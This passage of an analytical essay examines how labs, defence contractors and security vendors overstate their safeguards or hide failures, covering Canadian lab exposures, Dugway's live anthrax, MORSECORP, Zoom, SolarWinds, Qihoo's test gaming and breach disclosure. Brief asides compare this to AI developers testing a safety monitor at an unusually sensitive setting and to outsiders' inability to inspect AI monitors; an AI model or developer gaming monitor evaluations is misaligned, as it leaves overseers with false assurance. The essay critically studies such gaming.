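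Canada's count of confirmed exposures rose from 40 in 2022 to 71 in 2024. The figures below come from the Public Health Agency of Canada's annual report, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada*, in its editions for 2022 (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023), 2023 (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) and 2024 (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025).

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
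|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure reports received | 66 | 93 | 102 |
| Ruled out after investigation | 26 | 30 | 31 |
| Confirmed exposures | 40 | 63 | 71 |
| Confirmed or suspected infections | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| People affected | 93 | 85 | 132 |
| Active licences | 1,048 | 1,057 | 1,052 |
| Median days from incident to report | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |

The number of licences barely changed, so growth in the number of laboratories cannot explain the rise in confirmed exposures. Chance could easily explain the rise from 63 to 71, but less easily the whole increase from 40 in 2022 to 71 in 2024. If each of the 111 confirmed exposures in those two years had been equally likely to fall in either year, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

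That comparison is a little unfair, because 2022 had the lowest rate since the system's first full year in 2016. The pandemic had disrupted laboratory work, and some of the later increase is probably a return to normal. The 2024 rate was 67.5 exposures per 1,000 licences, compared with an average of 55.5 from 2016 to 2023, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 2024 rate was still higher than in any year before the pandemic except 2018.

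There is also direct evidence that reporting improved. During a 2023 inspection, officials found exposures dating back to 2016 that a laboratory had never reported. Nafees and colleagues explain that entering these cases late lengthened the reporting delays for 2023, so some of that year's 63 exposures seem to be older accidents. The agency had also run webinars, courses and inspections to encourage reporting, and Tran and colleagues suggest these may have contributed to the increase in 2024.

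The share of exposure reports that officials ruled out fell from 39% in 2022 to 30% in 2024. If better reporting were the only cause of the additional reports, one might expect them to include many minor events and false alarms. The fall is therefore slight evidence against the idea that laboratories had simply become quicker to report anything suspicious, although they may also have become better at recognising a real exposure. The number of infections would be more useful, since infections are harder to overlook than spills, but two, four and three cases are too few to reveal a trend.

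The best evidence for a real increase comes from hospitals and public health laboratories. Their rates in 2024 were significantly higher than in earlier years, while rates in some other sectors fell. A national campaign to improve reporting should have affected every sector. But hospitals may have responded to it more strongly, and one or two of the several sectors compared may stand out by chance.

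The rise in reported accidents most likely reflects both recovery from the pandemic and better reporting, perhaps with a real increase in accidents at hospitals. The data don't show how much each contributed. Canada does not collect the number of people working in each laboratory, so nobody can calculate accidents per worker or per hour. If the numbers fell, a regulator that wanted credit would face the same uncertainty.

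### Anthrax that was supposed to be dead

An accident can also stay out of the record because a laboratory has tested a control and wrongly concluded that it worked. Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, supplied other laboratories with anthrax spores that it believed it had killed with radiation. Researchers used the spores for work such as testing detectors, without the precautions that live anthrax requires. In May 2015 a company in Maryland found that a sample from Dugway could still grow.

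Dugway had been sending out live spores since 2004. GAO's 2016 review of high-containment laboratories put the total at 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors worldwide. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. The recipients had little reason to test material they believed was dead, so for more than a decade Dugway's records would have shown no known failures of the control in the field. Manheim and Lewis's table of 71 events omits these shipments, although it includes a 2005 anthrax shipment that exposed two workers.

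After irradiating a batch of spores, Dugway staff took a small sample and tried to grow it. If nothing grew, they treated the batch as dead. But more than half of the supposedly dead batches still in stock at Dugway turned out to contain live spores. The Defense Department's 2015 review found gaps in scientific knowledge about how to kill spores with radiation and weaknesses in the tests meant to confirm that the spores were dead, but no single cause for the failure.

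A small sample is a poor way to look for a few survivors. Suppose ten live spores remain in a batch and the laboratory tests 5% of it. The chance that the sample contains none of them is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

So the batch would pass more often than it failed. The laboratory could truthfully report that it had tested the batch and found no growth, but finding no growth in 5% of the batch does not show that the whole batch is dead. Spores damaged by radiation may also need time to recover, so a test soon after treatment could miss them.

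Dugway could have learned from similar failures elsewhere if anyone had collected them. GAO found that the select agent programme, the regulator that ran the reporting system, had identified 10 incidents of incomplete killing between 2003 and 2015. GAO then found 11 more that the programme had initially missed. The programme's forms did not require laboratories to mark such incidents, so its staff could not easily search for them.

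No outsider routinely checked laboratories' methods for killing dangerous microbes. According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, an institution's own designated official reviews these procedures. Even a conscientious official may lack the scientific evidence to judge whether a given dose of radiation is enough. The article recommends a research programme to test such procedures and notes that the United States still has no anonymous, blame-free system for laboratories to share mistakes involving select agents.

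The CDC, which regulates many of these laboratories, was similarly surprised in June 2007, when lightning struck near its new level 4 facility in Atlanta and both the main and backup power failed for about an hour. The outage shut down the system that keeps air flowing inward, one of the main barriers against a leak. GAO reports that construction workers had earlier cut a buried grounding cable, and nobody at the facility noticed because the CDC did not routinely check it. The building was not yet fully operational and held no dangerous microbes. Outside investigators later found a similar fault at the building that housed the CDC's older level 4 laboratories.

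### An unexplained death and a draft rule

Some possible laboratory infections go uncounted because no one confirms them. In October 2026 the journalist Alison Young reported in Healthbeat on the unexplained death of a worker at a plague institute in Irkutsk, Russia. The worker's job is a good reason to look for a laboratory infection, but it does not prove there was one. Manheim and Lewis exclude suspected but unconfirmed exposures, so their count would omit a death like this unless someone confirmed its cause.

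Even when the cause of a death is known, how the person was infected may still be disputed. Malcolm Casadaban, a researcher at the University of Chicago, died of plague in 2009 after working with the bacterium. The university blamed careless use of laboratory coats and gloves, but colleagues disputed this. Two years later, someone in the same laboratory developed an anthrax infection of the skin.

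In August 2026, NIH released a draft policy under which institutions would post all their incident reports publicly. The draft is not binding, and the policy's effect would depend on which reports "all" included. In the earlier illustration of 100 accidents, workers reported 48 to their institution, about 17 reached an outside body and 8 became public. The public count would rise from 8 to 48 if institutions posted everything workers reported, but only to about 17 if they posted just the reports they already sent outside.

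Publicity could also discourage workers from reporting, since many biosafety officers mentioned fear for jobs and funding. If workers reported 30% of noticed accidents instead of 60%, the public would see 24 accidents, still three times as many as before. The public would see fewer than before only if reporting fell below about 10%. But the institution, which has to fix the faulty equipment, would hear of only 24 accidents instead of 48. Leaving workers' names out of the posted reports would make them less reluctant to report, though colleagues in a small laboratory may guess who was involved.

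## How security vendors and contractors score their own protection too high

In cybersecurity, outsiders can sometimes compare an organization's claims with a second measurement of the same safeguard, which they could rarely do with laboratories. In one American case, the two figures differed by 246 points.

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, told the US Defense Department that it scored 104 out of a possible 110 for protecting sensitive military information on its networks. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure in the department's records until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The company admitted all this when it settled with the government in March 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay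 $4.6 Million*.

The scale covers 110 security requirements from NIST, the US standards agency. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much damage the gap could do. The possible deductions add up to 313, so the lowest score is

110 − 313 = −203

A contractor that scores 104 has lost 6 of the 313 points it could lose, or about 2%. One that scores −142 has lost 252, or about 80%. None of the 110 requirements is worth more than five points, so MORSECORP must have failed at least 51 of them to score −142.

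MORSECORP's network could have changed in the 18 months between the two scores. But the company also admitted that it had not fully implemented the requirements at any point between January 2018 and February 2023, and that some of the gaps could have let an attacker exploit the network or steal defence information. A contractor is supposed to base its score on a written security plan for each system, but MORSECORP had no consolidated plans of that kind until January 2021, the month it reported its score of 104.

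The score of 104 was an overstatement from July 2022 at the latest, because by then the company had better evidence and did not act on it. The admitted facts do not establish what it believed in January 2021. The government alleged that MORSECORP knew it was breaking the security terms of its contracts when it claimed payment for them. The company paid $4.6 million to settle that allegation under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. *For Better or MORSE* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as the first settlement under the Act based on a contractor's failure to update its score after a worse outside assessment.

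Kevin Berich, whom Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies as MORSECORP's head of security, started the case by filing a lawsuit. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, and Berich's share was $851,000. This makes it riskier for a company to keep quiet about a false score, because the people best placed to know about it have a financial reason to report it.

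### What the Defense Department found when it checked

The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) gives a contractor's self-assessment a confidence level of "Low" because the contractor generated the score itself. A score gets medium confidence if government assessors review the security plan with the contractor, and high confidence if they also visit the site, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*.

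The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarises five audits of 29 contractors between 2018 and 2023. Four of the audits found contractors that did not enforce strong passwords or multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Four found contractors that were slow to find or fix known weaknesses in their systems. Bidders for these contracts had to attest that they met the security requirements or would meet them, but all five audits found that the officials in charge of the contracts had not set up a process to verify this.

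In its 2022 audit of research contractors, the DoD Office of Inspector General recommended more verification. The head of the department's contracting policy office objected that applying the recommendation to older contracts would require new rules, new negotiations and substantial expense. The auditors replied that contracting officers already had the authority to demand further assessments.

Contractors were also failing important requirements. In *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, Henderson and Spence (2022) listed the ten requirements that the Defense Department's own assessors most often found unmet. Approved encryption was the most common failure, followed by multifactor authentication.

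These findings show that many contractors fell short of what they had promised. The inspector general's summary does not compare each contractor's reported score with an audited one, so readers can't tell from it how much contractors inflated their scores. MORSECORP is unusual because both of its scores are public.

### A certification programme, and its suspension

The department responded by setting up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, in 2019. The final rule, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), gives the program's purpose as verifying that contractors have put the required security measures in place. The first phase began on November 10, 2025 and relied on self-assessment. The second phase, due a year later, would have required many contractors handling sensitive information to get a certificate from an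 outside assessor.

On July 13, 2026 the department suspended the second phase. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the rules would drive many companies out of defence work, and puts small businesses' compliance costs at more than $7 billion. A task force is reviewing the whole programme. Meanwhile, the department relies on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments", according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, which uses the department's new name. A contractor with sensitive information grades itself every three years and affirms each year that it still complies.

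By September the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that over half supported the pause. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) also reports her objection that the certificates record a contractor's security on one day while attackers keep changing their methods. That is a fair criticism of any certificate, but it applies just as much to a self-assessment every three years. *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in late October. The second phase remained on hold.

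The assessors told Davies they were worried about how anyone would now prove that contractors were following the rules. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits them, called self-assessment "a failed methodology", though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Its most useful evidence comes from its own experience, since it has to meet the same 110 requirements. It admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest that would exist in almost any company, since technical staff who report a gap to their bosses may seem to be reporting their own poor performance.

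Outside assessors need checking too. A 2025 report by the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the department had no process to ensure that the Cyber AB authorised only assessors who met all the requirements. Contractors also choose and pay their assessors, which gives assessors an incentive to be lenient.

### Weapons scanners and encrypted calls

A contractor's score goes to one customer that has the power to inspect. Most buyers of security products have only the advertisement.

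Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use AI to look for weapons, and schools are among its main customers. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that the company made false claims about how well the scanners found weapons and ignored harmless objects. According to the complaint, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, a student was stabbed with it, and the false-alarm rate reached 50% when the school raised the scanner's sensitivity. Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The order bars it from making unsupported claims about detection and let certain school customers cancel their contracts. Evolv said the case concerned its past marketing language, not the value of the system.

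NCS4, a sports-security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, had already tested Evolv's scanner independently in 2021. BBC News reported in 2022 that the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, and that this result appeared only in a private version of the report, not the public one. IPVM, a security-equipment trade publication, obtained e-mails about the report's drafting and reported that Evolv had influenced the content of the public version. Evolv argued that publishing such details could help people who wanted to do harm.

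That may justify withholding which knives got through and where people carried them, but it doesn't justify withholding the miss rate, which a school needs when it chooses a scanner. With only 24 trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 61%, and even 24% would matter to a head teacher.

Zoom's claim was easier to test because it concerned how the product was built. The video-call company told users that it protected meetings with 256-bit keys and end-to-end encryption, which means that only the participants hold the keys. In April 2020, researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, examined Zoom's traffic and found 128-bit keys that came from Zoom's own servers. The key length matters less than who holds the keys, because a 128-bit key is still very hard to guess, but a company that holds the keys can decrypt the calls.

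Zoom conceded part of this before any regulator acted. In a blog post that same month, it acknowledged that it had used the term "end-to-end encryption" differently from its usual definition. The FTC alleged in November 2020 that the claims had misled users since at least 2016. It also alleged that Zoom had kept some recorded meetings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days, although Zoom told customers it encrypted recordings as soon as a meeting ended. Zoom settled without admitting the allegations. It paid no fine to the FTC but had to set up a security programme and have it independently assessed every two years. Two of the five commissioners dissented because they thought the terms were too weak.

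Zoom's customers could not have discovered the problem by using the product, since a call sounds the same whoever holds the encryption keys. This is the lemons problem again, except that a few specialists could check the claim from outside without Zoom's permission, and they did so within days of journalists raising the question. Outsiders cannot examine an AI company's internal monitor in that way.

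### SolarWinds and its security statement

SolarWinds, whose software manages other organisations' networks, told customers in a "Security Statement" on its website that it followed a NIST framework, enforced strong passwords and gave employees only the access they needed. In December 2020 the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates and used it to break into government agencies and businesses.

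The SEC, the US securities regulator, sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Its complaint compared SolarWinds's public security statement with the company's internal documents. In one presentation, Brown had written that the "current state of security leaves us in a very vulnerable state". A 2019 internal review of 325 controls from a more detailed NIST catalogue found that the company had a programme in place for about 6% of them and nothing in place for about 61%.

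The 6% figure is weaker evidence against SolarWinds than it looks. SolarWinds argued that the review was a preliminary look at whether a product could meet the government's standard for cloud services, which is more demanding than the framework in the statement. A company can follow that framework and still do badly against the harder standard. The internal messages about access and passwords are better evidence because they concern the same controls as the public claims. According to the SEC, employees had warned that too many people had administrator rights and that the company did not consistently apply its own password rules.

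In July 2024 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the case, including the claims about what SolarWinds told investors after the attack. He let the fraud claims over the security statement go ahead because the SEC had plausibly alleged that the passages on access controls and passwords were misleading. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling was not a finding that SolarWinds had lied. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before any court had made such a finding, and cannot sue again on the same claims. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases.

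The lawsuit gave outsiders a rare look at internal assessments written before the breach. Without the breach, the lawsuit would probably not have happened, and the security statement would have looked like any other company's.

### How independent product tests work

Several organisations test security software and publish the results, which gives buyers evidence that SolarWinds's customers lacked. Testers such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives install each product on an identical computer, expose it to recent malicious files and websites, and count how many it stops. They also run harmless programs to count false alarms. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, tests products that watch a company's computers for intruders. Its staff imitate a known hacking group step by step and record which steps each product detects. MITRE does not rank the products.

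Vendors can improve their test results without improving the product, for example by submitting a version that most customers don't use. In 2015 the testing labs AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had sent them a product that used a detection engine from a competitor, Bitdefender. The results were accurate for that version, but most of Qihoo's customers had one with the Bitdefender engine switched off by default. The labs withdrew the company's awards and rankings for the year. An AI developer could do the same as Qihoo by testing a monitor at a more sensitive setting than the one it normally uses.

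Vendors can also quote whichever measure suits them, so several can claim to have come top in the same round of MITRE's tests. MITRE reports separately whether a product only recorded an attacker's step, recognised it as suspicious, or did so only after the vendor changed the settings during the test. A vendor whose product recorded every step can advertise 100% visibility, even if its customers would have received no warning about many of them.

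Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, reanalysed several years of these public results. They graphed how each step of an attack led to the next and examined how much of the connected attack each product detected. This is closer to what a security team needs than a simple count of detected steps. A product that detects 18 of an attack's 20 steps scores 90% by that count. But if the two missed steps connect the first infected laptop to the stolen database, the team may see two minor alarms on different machines and never realise that they belong to one attack.

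Vendors can also decline to be tested. Three of the largest, Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, withdrew from MITRE's 2025 evaluation, saying they wanted their engineers to focus on products and customers' priorities. Only 11 vendors took part, down from 19 in 2024 and around 30 in 2023. The 2024 round was the first to count false alarms, which made it harder to do well by flagging everything, but there is no direct evidence that anyone left for this reason. Critics had long complained that the evaluations had become a marketing exercise, and preparing for one takes a lot of staff time. Customers cannot tell whether a vendor withdrew because it expected a bad result or because it had other priorities. Dye described the same problem for silent companies in general.

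Some vendors have used licence terms to stop others from publishing tests of their products. The practice goes back to the 1980s, when David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a comparison in which Oracle's database performed poorly. Oracle then changed its licence to forbid customers from publishing such results, and lawyers still call these terms DeWitt clauses. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, told customers not to publish reviews without its consent. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court ruled that the wording was deceptive.

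But a vendor may have a legitimate complaint about a test. In 2017 the security company CrowdStrike sued to stop NSS Labs, a commercial tester, from publishing results for its product, arguing in part that the test broke its licence terms. The court refused, and NSS Labs published the results. When the two companies settled in 2019, NSS Labs retracted them and acknowledged that it had not properly switched on the product's preventive features. A settlement is not a neutral finding, but testers can make mistakes that cost vendors sales. Letting vendors see and answer results before publication, without giving them a veto, would deal with most such mistakes.

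### How common is overstatement?

These cases don't show how often contractors overstate their security. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025), the MORSECORP settlement was only the ninth in a Justice Department campaign against cybersecurity fraud that began in 2021. The department finds its cases through whistleblowers, hotline complaints, referrals and reports of breaches, so it mostly examines companies that someone already suspects. The inspector general helped investigate five such contractors and found poorly managed weaknesses at all five, but this doesn't show that all contractors have them.

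Surveys cover more companies, though most come from firms that sell help with compliance. IT Brew's *Virtually no defense contractors are meeting the DoD's cybersecurity standards* (2022) describes a poll of 300 contractors for one such firm, CyberSheath. The contractors reported an average score of −23, and fewer than 13% reported 70 or more, so MORSECORP's 104 was far from typical. The low scores suggest poor security, but they are mildly encouraging about honesty, because a contractor that wanted to deceive the government would be unlikely to report −23.

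By 2026 the average score in CyberSheath's survey had risen to +51. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 65% of contractors were highly confident in their self-assessed readiness, down from 94% in 2024. The prospect of an outside assessment may have made them examine their own systems more closely. In another survey, reported by MeriTalk, 96% were confident their score would hold up under review, but only 60% had a current score on file. So at least 36% were confident in a score they had not filed or had let lapse.

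The closest figure to a failure rate for contractors comes from those that had already faced an outside assessor. In CyberSheath's 2026 survey, as MeriTalk reports, 63% of them said they had passed on the first attempt, so up to 37% had not. Nearly all of those assessed had paid a specialist to help them prepare. Companies seldom book an assessment they expect to fail, so many of those that failed had probably overrated themselves, though some may have missed by only a few points. Contractors that had not yet sought a certificate would probably do worse.

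One test of consumer products covered nearly a whole market. In 2019 AV-Comparatives collected 250 apps from Google's app store that claimed to protect Android phones from malware, and tested each against 2,000 common malicious apps. Only 80 of the 250 caught more than 30% of the malicious apps without raising false alarms. Another 32 had disappeared from the store by the time the results came out. Some apps approved any app whose name was on a list and flagged everything else, without examining files. A few even flagged themselves because their makers had forgotten to add them to the list. More than half of the products in this market therefore claimed to protect phones but provided little protection. Many came from amateurs or from companies that mainly wanted to show advertisements, so the failure rate is weak evidence about defence contractors or large security firms.

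The Defense Department could measure fairly cheaply how many of its contractors overstate their scores. It already has their self-assessed scores and plans to do some assessments of its own during the pause. If it chose 100 contractors at random and found that 30 had overstated their scores, the true share would probably be between about 21% and 39%. The choice would have to be random, because assessing the contractors it already suspects would produce another collection of bad cases. The department would also have to publish both scores for each contractor, with the names removed if necessary.

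## How companies play down breaches after they happen

A breach gives outsiders evidence about a company's security that advertisements and self-assigned scores can't. But the company usually writes the first account of the breach, and often nobody else can examine its systems. If it announces that the intruders saw only a few e-mails, it is making a claim about how well its controls contained the intrusion.

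### What companies must disclose

A company listed on an American stock exchange has to tell investors about any "material" cybersecurity incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A rule the SEC adopted in 2023 requires it to do this on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce major events between regular reports. Under Item 1.05 of the form, the company has to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. If it doesn't yet know some of this, it has to amend the filing later. The US attorney general can allow a delay for reasons of national security or public safety.

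A company must file with the SEC within four business days of deciding that a breach is material, and it must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the breach. A company that takes six weeks to decide and three days to file has met the four-day deadline, although the SEC could still argue that six weeks was too long. A company that decides the breach is not material does not have to file.

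The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people whose data a company holds, not its investors. A company must report a breach of personal data to a national data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company can supply the authority with details in stages. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report, so that the authority can check the company's decisions.

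A breach may have to be reported under one regime but not the other. A theft of valuable source code would not have to be reported under the GDPR if it involved no personal data. A company might have to report a leak of a few hundred medical records to the authority within three days, but the leak might never appear in a filing to investors.

Both regimes face pressure to require less. Trade associations want the SEC to rescind its rules and rely on older ones, according to the legal website freewritings.law. Failing that, they want it to count only incidents that cause "actual harm" and material disruption. A test that required disruption could exclude many thefts of information, since a spy who wants to stay in a network has good reason not to disrupt it. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks that any relief also cover foreign companies listed in the United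 States. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the reporting deadline to 96 hours and to require reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches.

### Four companies, one attack

In October 2024 the SEC settled with four technology companies over what they had told investors about intrusions linked to the SolarWinds attack. The companies neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

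| Company | What it knew, according to the SEC | What it told investors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Two intrusions linked to the attack, in which hackers took gigabytes of data | Cyberattacks could happen and could cause harm | $4 million |
| Avaya | Hackers had read e-mails and opened at least 145 files in its cloud storage | Hackers had accessed a "limited number" of e-mails | $1 million |
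| Check Point | Hackers had been in its network for months and installed unauthorised software | Generic wording about intrusions, almost unchanged since before the attack | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | Hackers had taken at least half the code for each of three parts of its product and reached about 31,000 customers' encrypted credentials | Hackers had taken some code and reached some credentials, without these quantities | $990,000 |

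Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* explains that the SEC charged all four companies with negligence, so it did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. The companies played down their breaches in three ways.

Public companies list the risks they face in their annual reports. Unisys warned there that attackers could get into its systems, though it knew that some already had. An investor who read the warning would not have learned of the intrusions. The SEC also found that Unisys lacked adequate procedures for reporting such incidents to the people who decided what to disclose. The people who wrote the warning may therefore have known less than the company's security staff.

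Avaya and Mimecast each disclosed a small part of their breach and left out a larger part. Avaya mentioned the e-mails but not the files. In January 2021 Mimecast said that the hackers had targeted a "low single digit number" of its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. It later acknowledged that they had also reached encrypted credentials, but it did not tell investors that these belonged to about 31,000 customers, most of its customer base. A reader who saw only the first number would have badly misjudged the breach, even though both numbers could be correct, since one counts the customers the hackers targeted and the other counts those whose credentials they could have taken.

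After the attack, Check Point kept the generic wording it had used before. It said in its reports that intrusions occurred from time to time and that none had caused "any material adverse impact to our business or operations". Wording this general fits almost any year, so investors cannot tell from it whether anything has happened.

### Did the missing details matter?

Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They argued that the agency was judging the companies with hindsight, that the details it cited would not have mattered to investors, and that it should treat hacked companies as victims of a crime. They also warned that fear of penalties would lead companies to fill their reports with trivial incidents. Lawyers took the dissent as a sign of how enforcement might change if Donald Trump won the election the following month, according to Perkins Coie's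 *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*.

Their objection is strongest for Check Point. The company said its investigation had found no evidence that the hackers reached customer data, code or other sensitive information. According to the law firm McDermott, the SEC considered the intrusion material partly because the hackers had access "unmonitored for several months" and tried to move further into the network. The SEC also considered their links to a foreign state important because Check Point sells security products. These reasons are plausible, but a reasonable investor might not have cared about an intrusion in which the hackers apparently took nothing of value.

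The objection is much weaker for Mimecast and Unisys. Mimecast sells e-mail security, so its customers would care how many of them had credentials within the hackers' reach. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the SEC noted that all four companies served large private and government clients and depended on their reputations to keep them. Avaya falls in between. The 145 files may have been a tiny fraction of what it stored, but Avaya had chosen to describe what the hackers accessed, and that included the files.

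American law treats a half-truth more severely than silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab*, a 2024 ruling on a different kind of disclosure, the Supreme Court gave the example of a child who ate a whole cake, who tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he says nothing. By that standard, Mimecast's omission of the larger number matters more because the company had volunteered a smaller one.

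The SEC penalised the companies for what they wrote after the breaches. The companies were victims, as the commissioners said, but a victim can still give a misleading account of what happened.

The penalties raise another, possibly more serious problem, because a company that looked only at these three would see almost no reward for partial honesty. Mimecast and Avaya told investors about the attack but left things out, while Check Point did not mention it specifically. Yet Check Point paid only $5,000 more than Mimecast and $5,000 less than Avaya. Kaplow and Shavell, by contrast, recommend leniency for self-reporting.

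All four companies settled, so no court ruled on the claims against them. The judge in the SolarWinds case had recently taken a narrower view. He dismissed claims about the company's risk warnings, among others, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*. But in 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over reports that presented a risk as hypothetical after it had allegedly come true.

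### What share prices reveal about hidden attacks

The four settlements involve companies that a regulator chose to investigate. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, looked for signs of concealment across many listed companies. They could not observe attacks that stayed secret, so they compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with undisclosed attacks that outsiders later discovered. They measured how far each company's share price fell in the month the attack became known.

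Shares fell by about 0.7% after attacks that companies had disclosed and by about 3.6% after attacks they had withheld. For a company worth $1 billion, those are losses of $7 million and $36 million. By comparison, the SEC's penalties for all four companies in the SolarWinds settlements totaled just under $7 million.

The researchers conclude that managers disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones. This fits the theory that companies benefit from staying silent when outsiders cannot tell whether they have bad news. The researchers also used the two price falls to estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance of one.

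Disclosing an attack lowers a company's share price less when investors already suspect one, because the price already reflects some of the expected loss. Suppose an attack would reduce a company's value by 5%. If investors suspect nothing, the price falls by the full 5% when the company announces it. If they think an attack is 40% likely, the price has already fallen by 2%, and confirming it takes off only the remaining 3%. Rumours, or a wave of attacks on similar companies, can therefore make a manager more likely to disclose an attack even if the law has not changed.

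The comparison has a weakness that the authors could not fully remove, because the withheld attacks they studied are the ones that came out. Suppose companies hide 100 attacks without regard to severity. Twenty are serious and would reduce the share price by 5%, and 80 are mild and would reduce it by 0.5%. If outsiders discover 60% of the serious attacks but only 10% of the mild ones, they find 12 serious and 8 mild, and the average fall is

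(12 × 5% + 8 × 0.5%) ÷ 20 = 3.2%

All 100 hidden attacks together average only 1.4%. Disclosed attacks with the same mix of severity would also average 1.4%, so the discovered attacks would look more than twice as bad even though nobody had chosen to hide the worst ones. This gap is smaller than the fivefold one in the study, but these numbers are invented, and others could produce a larger gap.

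Investors may also have punished the concealment itself. When a journalist exposes an attack that a company hid, its shares may fall because investors wonder what else it has hidden. Some of the 3.6% fall would then reflect lost trust rather than the severity of the attack. The 40% estimate has both problems because it comes from the same price falls, and it also depends on a model of how managers decide.

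Although outsiders sometimes notice a breach before the company does, a follow-up study by Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) suggests that insiders often knew about the attacks their companies withheld. It found significant insider trading before those attacks became public. Managers were less likely to trade on an attack before disclosing it when state law clearly required disclosure than when they had more discretion. Vague rules may therefore give managers time to protect their own savings as well as the company's reputation.

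### How Uber hid a breach from its regulator

A criminal trial can sometimes show what a particular manager knew or intended, which share prices cannot. In November 2016 two hackers told Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, that they had taken data from the company. The data covered about 57 million riders and drivers and included the licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. Ten days earlier, Sullivan had testified under oath to the FTC, which was investigating Uber's security after a breach in 2014.

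Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewarded researchers for reporting flaws and had a nominal limit of $10,000. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated that they had not taken or stored any data. The FTC continued its investigation without learning of the new breach.

Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, asked about the incident. According to prosecutors, Sullivan misled him about the payment and edited a colleague's draft summary to remove the fact that the hackers had obtained a large amount of personal data. Uber's new management investigated further and announced the breach in November 2017, a year after the hackers' message. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the company €600,000 for failing to report the breach within 72 hours, as Dutch law required.

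A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Sullivan appealed, arguing among other things that the agreements had given the hackers permission after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected that argument in March 2025 and upheld both convictions.

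Unlike the SEC settlements, the verdict established that someone hid a breach on purpose. It does not show that Sullivan was the only person responsible. His lawyers pointed out that the chief executive at the time and one of Uber's lawyers had known about the payment. Uber kept the incident from a regulator that was already asking about its safeguards, much as Texas A&M officials told GAO's staff nothing about their infections. The incident came out because Uber changed its leadership, and regulators cannot count on that happening.

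### Have disclosures improved since 2023?

In about the first year of the SEC's new rule, only 26 companies reported an incident under Item 1.05, according to the law firm Debevoise (2025). In many of the early filings, companies stated that the incident had no material effect on their finances or operations, even though Item 1.05 is meant for material incidents. They may have been unsure of the rule or wanted to appear open. In May 2024 the SEC advised companies to use a different heading, Item 8.01, for voluntary reports.

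Companies followed that advice. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counts 41 companies that disclosed incidents after April 2024, 26 under the voluntary heading and 15 under the mandatory one, Item 1.05. An Item 1.05 filing is now more informative because it usually means the company considers the incident serious. But the shift would also have reduced the number of Item 1.05 filings even if hackers had broken into just as many companies as before.

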